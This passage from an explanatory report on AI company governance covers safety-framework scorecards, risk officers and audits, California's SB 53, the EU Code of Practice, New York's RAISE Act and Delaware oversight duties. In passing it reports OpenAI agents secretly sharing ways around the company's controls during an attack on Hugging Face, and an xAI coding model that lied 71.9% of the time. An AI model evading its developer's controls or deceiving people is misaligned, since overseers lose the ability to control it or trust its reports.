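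Auditors' access to evidence may cause the most arguments. Auditors who see only written policies can confirm that a rule exists, but they need logs and interviews to find out whether anyone follows it. Audits related to Boeing's 737 MAX found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures. At an AI developer, the most useful evidence can also be the most dangerous to leak. Gomez and colleagues proposed monitored, time-limited sessions, similar to the access OpenAI gave Apollo Research to the private reasoning of two models. If a company still refused access, they proposed that auditors give the board only "limited assurance" and explain what they could not check. These designs are sensible, but the paper does not report a trial of them at any AI company.

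### What 12 companies promised in writing

Outsiders rarely see a company's audits, but they can read its safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these documents for the research organisation SaferAI. They gave each company a score from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which were based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed all the scores.

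Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On governance, Cohere scored 7% and Anthropic 49%, and the median was 20%. The criteria describe mature industries, so low scores were to be expected.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best score among its peers on every criterion would score 75% for governance and 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. They suggested that companies could copy governance practices from older industries but had not done so, whereas good methods for measuring AI risk might not exist yet. That is plausible, but the 75% does not show that one company could keep all the promises that earned the best scores. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers, and a company with less capable models may find it easier to make a promise it will seldom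 have to act on.

Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, including OpenAI and Meta. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because the company's general internal audit covers its framework. It was unclear whether Microsoft's auditors would examine the AI risks themselves or only check that staff had followed procedure. Eight companies scored zero on having an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, though the researchers could not tell whether the officer's job was to make decisions or to challenge them.

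G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% for its management risk committee and 90% for promising annual external audits. The study disclosed that SaferAI had contributed to G42's framework. That contribution could have biased the scoring, but a company advised by SaferAI would also be likely to write a framework that scores well on SaferAI's criteria.

The study's main limitation is that it scored written commitments rather than conduct. It gave OpenAI only 25% for encouraging staff to speak up, because its framework did not include a promise to protect them from retaliation. However, the framework refers staff to OpenAI's separate Raising Concerns Policy, which prohibits retaliation. The scoring can also be too generous. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually publish them. The researchers also did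 not judge whether a promised process was any good, so a company could earn credit for setting a threshold that was far too high.

Some of the documents have changed too. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, before version 3 removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and both lost points. Google DeepMind, for instance, replaced the names of three safety councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". The new text is less informative, but it does not show that the councils lost any power.

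### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers conduct as well as documents. For the newest edition, released in July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, public evidence and a survey of the companies. The institute averaged the experts' grades but kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of grades as far apart as A and F.

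| Developer | Stelling and colleagues: governance | Risk officer | Internal audit | Future of Life Institute: governance | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | B | B- |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% | C | C+ |
| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 50% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% | F | D |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 0% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% | C- | C |

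Of the other companies in the index, Alibaba Cloud received a D- for governance, and DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai each received an F.

Among the five developers that both scorecards cover, both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second on governance. They rank Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in opposite orders, partly because their definitions of governance differ. Three of the four indicators behind the institute's governance grade concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's structure and mandate. The institute counts risk governance under safety frameworks, so a company could hire an excellent audit team and see little change in its governance grade.

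The index has other weaknesses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, so the experts had less evidence about them and may have treated some missing answers as evidence of bad practice. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, an advocacy group that has sharply criticised OpenAI. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's C for governance does not reflect the Hugging Face attack, the slowdown of Astra or the dismissal of the three safety researchers.

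The written advice is more useful than the grades for deciding what to change. The Future of Life Institute recommended changes that each company could make without waiting for better science. It told Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and set up independent audits, because it was unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. It urged Meta to establish ways to audit its framework, and OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group.

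### Evidence from banks

Banks have employed risk officers long enough for researchers to compare results. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied large American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They scored the strength and independence of each company's risk management, using facts such as whether it had a chief risk officer and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, better operating results and lower tail risk, meaning smaller losses on the worst days for their shares.

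In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) compared banks by whom their risk officer reported to. During the 2007–2008 crisis, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had higher share returns and returns on equity than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly did not predict better results.

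These studies found associations, which may arise because cautious banks both give their risk officers more power and lend more carefully. Hiring a risk officer can even be associated with greater risk. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, found that American banks expanded their use of new and complex derivatives after appointing one. They argued that some risk officers promoted derivatives to raise returns, and that traders policed themselves less once someone else was responsible for managing risk. Engineers at an AI company could likewise become less careful if they assumed that the risk officer would catch their mistakes.

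The finding about reporting lines probably carries over best to AI, because it concerns who hears bad news rather than how to value a loan. The importance of a risk officer's standing may carry over too, but a senior officer is not necessarily independent. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for example, is a co-founder who helps build the models he reviews.

Other differences make the bank results a weak guide. Banks have long records of defaults, which help risk officers estimate losses and researchers see who was right. AI developers have few serious incidents to learn from, and none of the catastrophes their frameworks address. The two crisis studies also measured success largely by what happened to the bank and its shareholders. An AI accident could mainly hurt other people, so a risk officer might protect the company's finances and still leave the public exposed.

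Neither of those studies tested the effect of internal audit. Schuett cited research that links it to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better information security, but well-run companies are also more likely to invest in good auditors. AI developers could produce better evidence themselves. A company planning to audit 20 teams could pick ten at random to audit first and audit the others a year later. If the first ten missed fewer required tests than the others in the meantime, the audits would be the most likely explanation.

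## What the law requires of internal oversight

AI companies wrote most of the rules described so far themselves, and until recently nobody could fine them for breaking one. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own safety framework. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The European Union imposes duties that extend to the board, and Delaware's courts can hold directors liable for ignoring a company's most serious risks.

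Most of these duties concern process. For example, a developer must assess a model's risks before releasing it and publish a summary. A duty to reach a safe result would forbid developers from releasing a model that was too dangerous, however carefully they had assessed it. Legislators in California and New York both passed bills with such a duty, but neither became law in that form.

### California's SB 53

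SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it reviews the evidence before releasing a model or using it extensively internally, and which "internal governance practices" ensure that staff follow the procedures.

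SB 53 lets each company choose its own internal oversight practices. It doesn't require a board committee, a risk officer or a reviewer who can stop a launch. A developer whose chief executive decided everything alone could probably comply, as long as its framework described that arrangement.

The developer must also give information to outsiders. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and explain any material change to its framework within 30 days. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of its models. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

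SB 53 does not itself forbid the release of a dangerous model. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Under SB 53, a company whose framework rules out releasing a model with unacceptable remaining risk would break the law by releasing such a model, though the company usually decides what risk is acceptable.

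#### Incident reports

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls is reportable without such harm, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it.

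OpenAI's July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not trigger any disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. No one is known to have been hurt, and the attack caused far less than $1 billion of damage. It is less clear whether the exception for deception applies, because OpenAI's agents secretly shared ways around its controls, and a test designed to elicit hacking is not obviously a test designed to elicit deception of OpenAI. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said it was a mistake that the law did not cover the attack.

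In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, wrote that this broke with the assumption that companies always prefer fewer rules. The change would require OpenAI to report more, but it would also apply to rivals that have had less reason to build monitoring for models in training.

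#### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

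Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give each person who makes a report monthly updates. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. Directors can therefore learn about problems without relying on every manager in the chain to pass them on.

The protection has gaps. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so it might not have protected the conversations behind OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026. The legislature dropped contractors from the protection before passing the bill. Winshell (2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower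 law when they report a violation.

#### Penalties

Penalties under California's SB 53 depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the attorney general can sue for them. Legislators had earlier considered a maximum of $10 million. As of early December 2026, California was not publicly known to have fined anyone under the law. Attorney General Rob Bonta has planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. From January 2027, the state must produce annual reports on incidents and whistleblower complaints, without naming the companies.

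### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm to public health or safety. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies may decline to sign it, as Meta did, but must then show compliance another way.

The Code is much more specific than SB 53 about who should be responsible for risk. A company is presumed to have divided responsibility properly if it makes the following assignments, as appropriate to the risks of its models.

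| Responsibility | Who should hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Managing the risks of research and products | The executives who run that work |
| Supporting and monitoring those executives | An executive who does not run research or product development |
| Checking that the whole process works | An audit chief or similar person, supported by internal audit |

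This closely follows the three lines model. Signatories also commit to giving these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promoting a healthy risk culture, for instance by letting staff challenge decisions. A framework that METR (2025) drafted with reference to the Code has separate headings for responsibilities, resources and risk culture.

The rule about monitoring may conflict with how some companies are organized. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is also its chief science officer, and OpenAI's vice president of research and safety manages both research and safety work. Neither arrangement proves a breach, since a company could give the monitoring role to someone else or justify a different structure, but a regulator would have good reason to ask who holds the role.

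OpenAI gives oversight for EU purposes to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in Europe. A parent company can usually replace a subsidiary's directors, so this board's independence depends heavily on who sits on it and whether it could refuse to offer a model in Europe. OpenAI also presents material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

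EU law comes closer than SB 53 to requiring a safe result. Signatories to the EU's code of practice commit to proceeding with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the European Commission can disagree and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, and it is not publicly known to have fined any developer under them.

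### New York's RAISE Act

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed that ban and brought the law much closer to SB 53.

New York's amended AI safety law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The deadline is shorter than California's 15 days, but the reports are exempt from New York's public records law. The law's definition of loss of control requires death or bodily injury, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might go unreported.

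A first violation of New York's RAISE Act can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state is still building its capacity to enforce the law. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that also takes effect in 2027.

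| Law | Main duties of process | Duty about the result | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Only what the framework promises | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and Code | Assess risks, assign responsibility, report serious incidents | Mitigate systemic risks and proceed only if they are acceptable | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
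| RAISE Act | Register, publish a framework, report incidents | No ban on dangerous releases | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Directors' duty of oversight in Delaware

OpenAI's public benefit corporation, Anthropic and Alphabet are all Delaware companies, so their directors owe a duty of oversight under that state's law. Shareholders can sue directors for breaching it, but any damages go to the company, not to people its products have hurt.

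The duty comes from the *Caremark* ruling of 1996. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million after authorities accused its staff of illegally paying doctors for referrals. The court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about whether the company is obeying the law. A later ruling confirmed that, to prove a breach, a shareholder must show either that the directors made no real attempt to set up such a system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings.

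In both cases the directors must have acted in bad faith, which means they knew they were failing in their duty and were not merely careless. Before shareholders can question witnesses, they also have to set out specific facts, usually from board minutes and papers. The judge in *Caremark* called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

The SolarWinds case shows that directors can oversee a risk poorly without being held liable. Hackers used the software company's product to break into its customers' systems, and shareholders sued, alleging that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. A Delaware court dismissed the case in 2022 because the directors had assigned the subject to committees, and poor reporting by those committees did not amount to bad faith. The court also gave weight to the company's not having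 broken a cybersecurity law.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), by contrast, Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed. Three people had died after eating ice cream contaminated with listeria, and the maker, Blue Bell, nearly ran out of money. Its board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must report problems. Managers had received alarming test results, but the board's minutes showed no sign that the directors had heard of them. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and that following some food regulations did not show that Blue Bell's board was monitoring safety.

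A Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. Managers decided when to raise safety with the board. The directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The court allowed the main claim against them to proceed, and insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle it.

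For a frontier developer, AI safety is probably as central as food safety was to Blue Bell. A board that wanted to defend itself would need minutes showing that:

- a named committee was responsible for AI safety and met regularly;
- managers had to report serious incidents to it, including those in training and testing;
- directors read the reports, asked questions and recorded what they decided; and
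- someone checked that managers had done what the board asked.

OpenAI's SSC would make it hard to argue that the company had no oversight system. Zico Kolter's testimony that the SSC twice requested delays would also help the directors. A claim over the Hugging Face attack would then depend on whether the directors knew of the early signs and ignored them. If nobody told them, they would have a good defence against that charge, although their ignorance would suggest that the oversight system was weak.

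SB 53 may make it easier to bring claims that directors failed in their duty of oversight. It helped SolarWinds' directors that their company had not broken a law, but a California developer that ignores its own framework does break the law. The quarterly whistleblower reports will also show what directors knew. In 2023 a Delaware court extended the duty of oversight to officers within their own areas, so it could apply to an executive responsible for a safety framework. However, no Delaware court is known to have ruled on an oversight claim about a frontier model.

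### Did the release of GPT-5.3-Codex break SB 53?

The most prominent allegation of a breach of SB 53 came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, when the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

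The disputed clause concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI, although most of the argument was about the public release. OpenAI reads the clause narrowly, as requiring the safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy. In defending this reading in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company called the framework's wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which predates the dispute, gives the company some support because it said only that High cyber models "probably" require misalignment safeguards.

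Another part of the framework, on long-range autonomy, supports the critics. It separately proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for models rated High, so the cyber clause would add very little if it also applied only to models with that autonomy.

The lack of a robust test for long-range autonomy also weakened OpenAI's factual case. The company relied instead on substitute tests and the judgement of experts, including its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). It also acknowledged that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on those risks. If a court accepted the critics' reading, OpenAI would struggle to show that it had met the standard.

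SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no similar exception for breaking a framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the clause meant. The allegation remains unproved. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling or fine is publicly known.

### Do penalties encourage weaker promises?

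If a company can be fined for breaking its framework, its lawyers have a reason to put less in it. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as its SB 53 framework. OpenAI also kept the older Preparedness Framework, partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
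| Top level of cyber capability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Almost the same definition, but no automatic halt |
| Outside experts | OpenAI "will" use them if it thinks the case warrants it and they are available | OpenAI "may" use them |
| Safety Advisory Group | Decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and assesses safeguards | Makes recommendations that inform the decision |
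| Internal use | Covers major internal agents, and Critical models during development | Covers some internal use, for the risk that a model evades oversight |
| Harmful manipulation | Excluded | Included, but the method is still exploratory |
| Who manages changes | The SAG oversees the framework | The legal department oversees updates |

Not For Private Gain called the new framework a "watered-down version" of the old document. That criticism is fair on the halt and on internal use. The promise about outside experts changed less than the group suggested, because the older version also depended on OpenAI's judgement. The new framework is broader in other ways, since it covers manipulation and much smaller disasters.

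OpenAI reasonably explains that it keeps two documents because the laws define catastrophic risk differently from its Preparedness Framework and depend on how much computing power went into training a model. A separate document can follow the legal definitions while the company experiments with its own. But this does not explain why OpenAI dropped the halt. The coverage of internal use may also be too narrow for SB 53, which requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use in general and mentions evasion of oversight only as one example.

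The change also affects what California could enforce. The new framework has no equivalent of the clause in dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, the state might be unable to fine it for failing to follow its framework. OpenAI could still be liable if it had misled the public about keeping the promise, because the ban on misleading statements covers everything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk.

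Anthropic made a similar choice shortly before SB 53 took effect, publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, described the compliance document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. She is not a neutral observer, because she writes for the Midas Project, which had accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Still, two leading developers have separated their legal duties from their more detailed promises, which is some evidence of the side effect.

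The fine is probably too small to be the whole explanation. Suppose keeping a promise to halt development would cost a company $50 million. A $1 million fine gives it little reason to keep the promise, and not much more reason to avoid making it. Companies probably worry more about shareholder lawsuits and the embarrassment of an official finding.

Companies also weakened promises they could not be fined for breaking. OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before SB 53 became law. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, after moving its legal duties to another document. Competition explains both changes at least as well as the threat of a penalty.

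Strict promises can distort a company's evidence about its models as well as the text of its policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", Gallagher reported. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Precise promises are also the easiest to enforce, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to remove them. A week after xAI set its 50% limit on lying in the MASK test, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Under SB 53, xAI might have had to defend that argument before a judge, which it would have avoided with a vaguer promise.

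Raising the fine would make companies more likely to keep their promises, but also more cautious about making them. A legal minimum would limit that problem, because no company could promise less than the law requires. Gallagher suggested that an expert body could write the standards under government supervision, as happens in American accounting. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that AI changes too quickly for legislators to define the best technical standards. His objection is weaker for rules about governance, because a law could require every developer to name someone outside the product and research teams who can stop a launch, without specifying how to test models.
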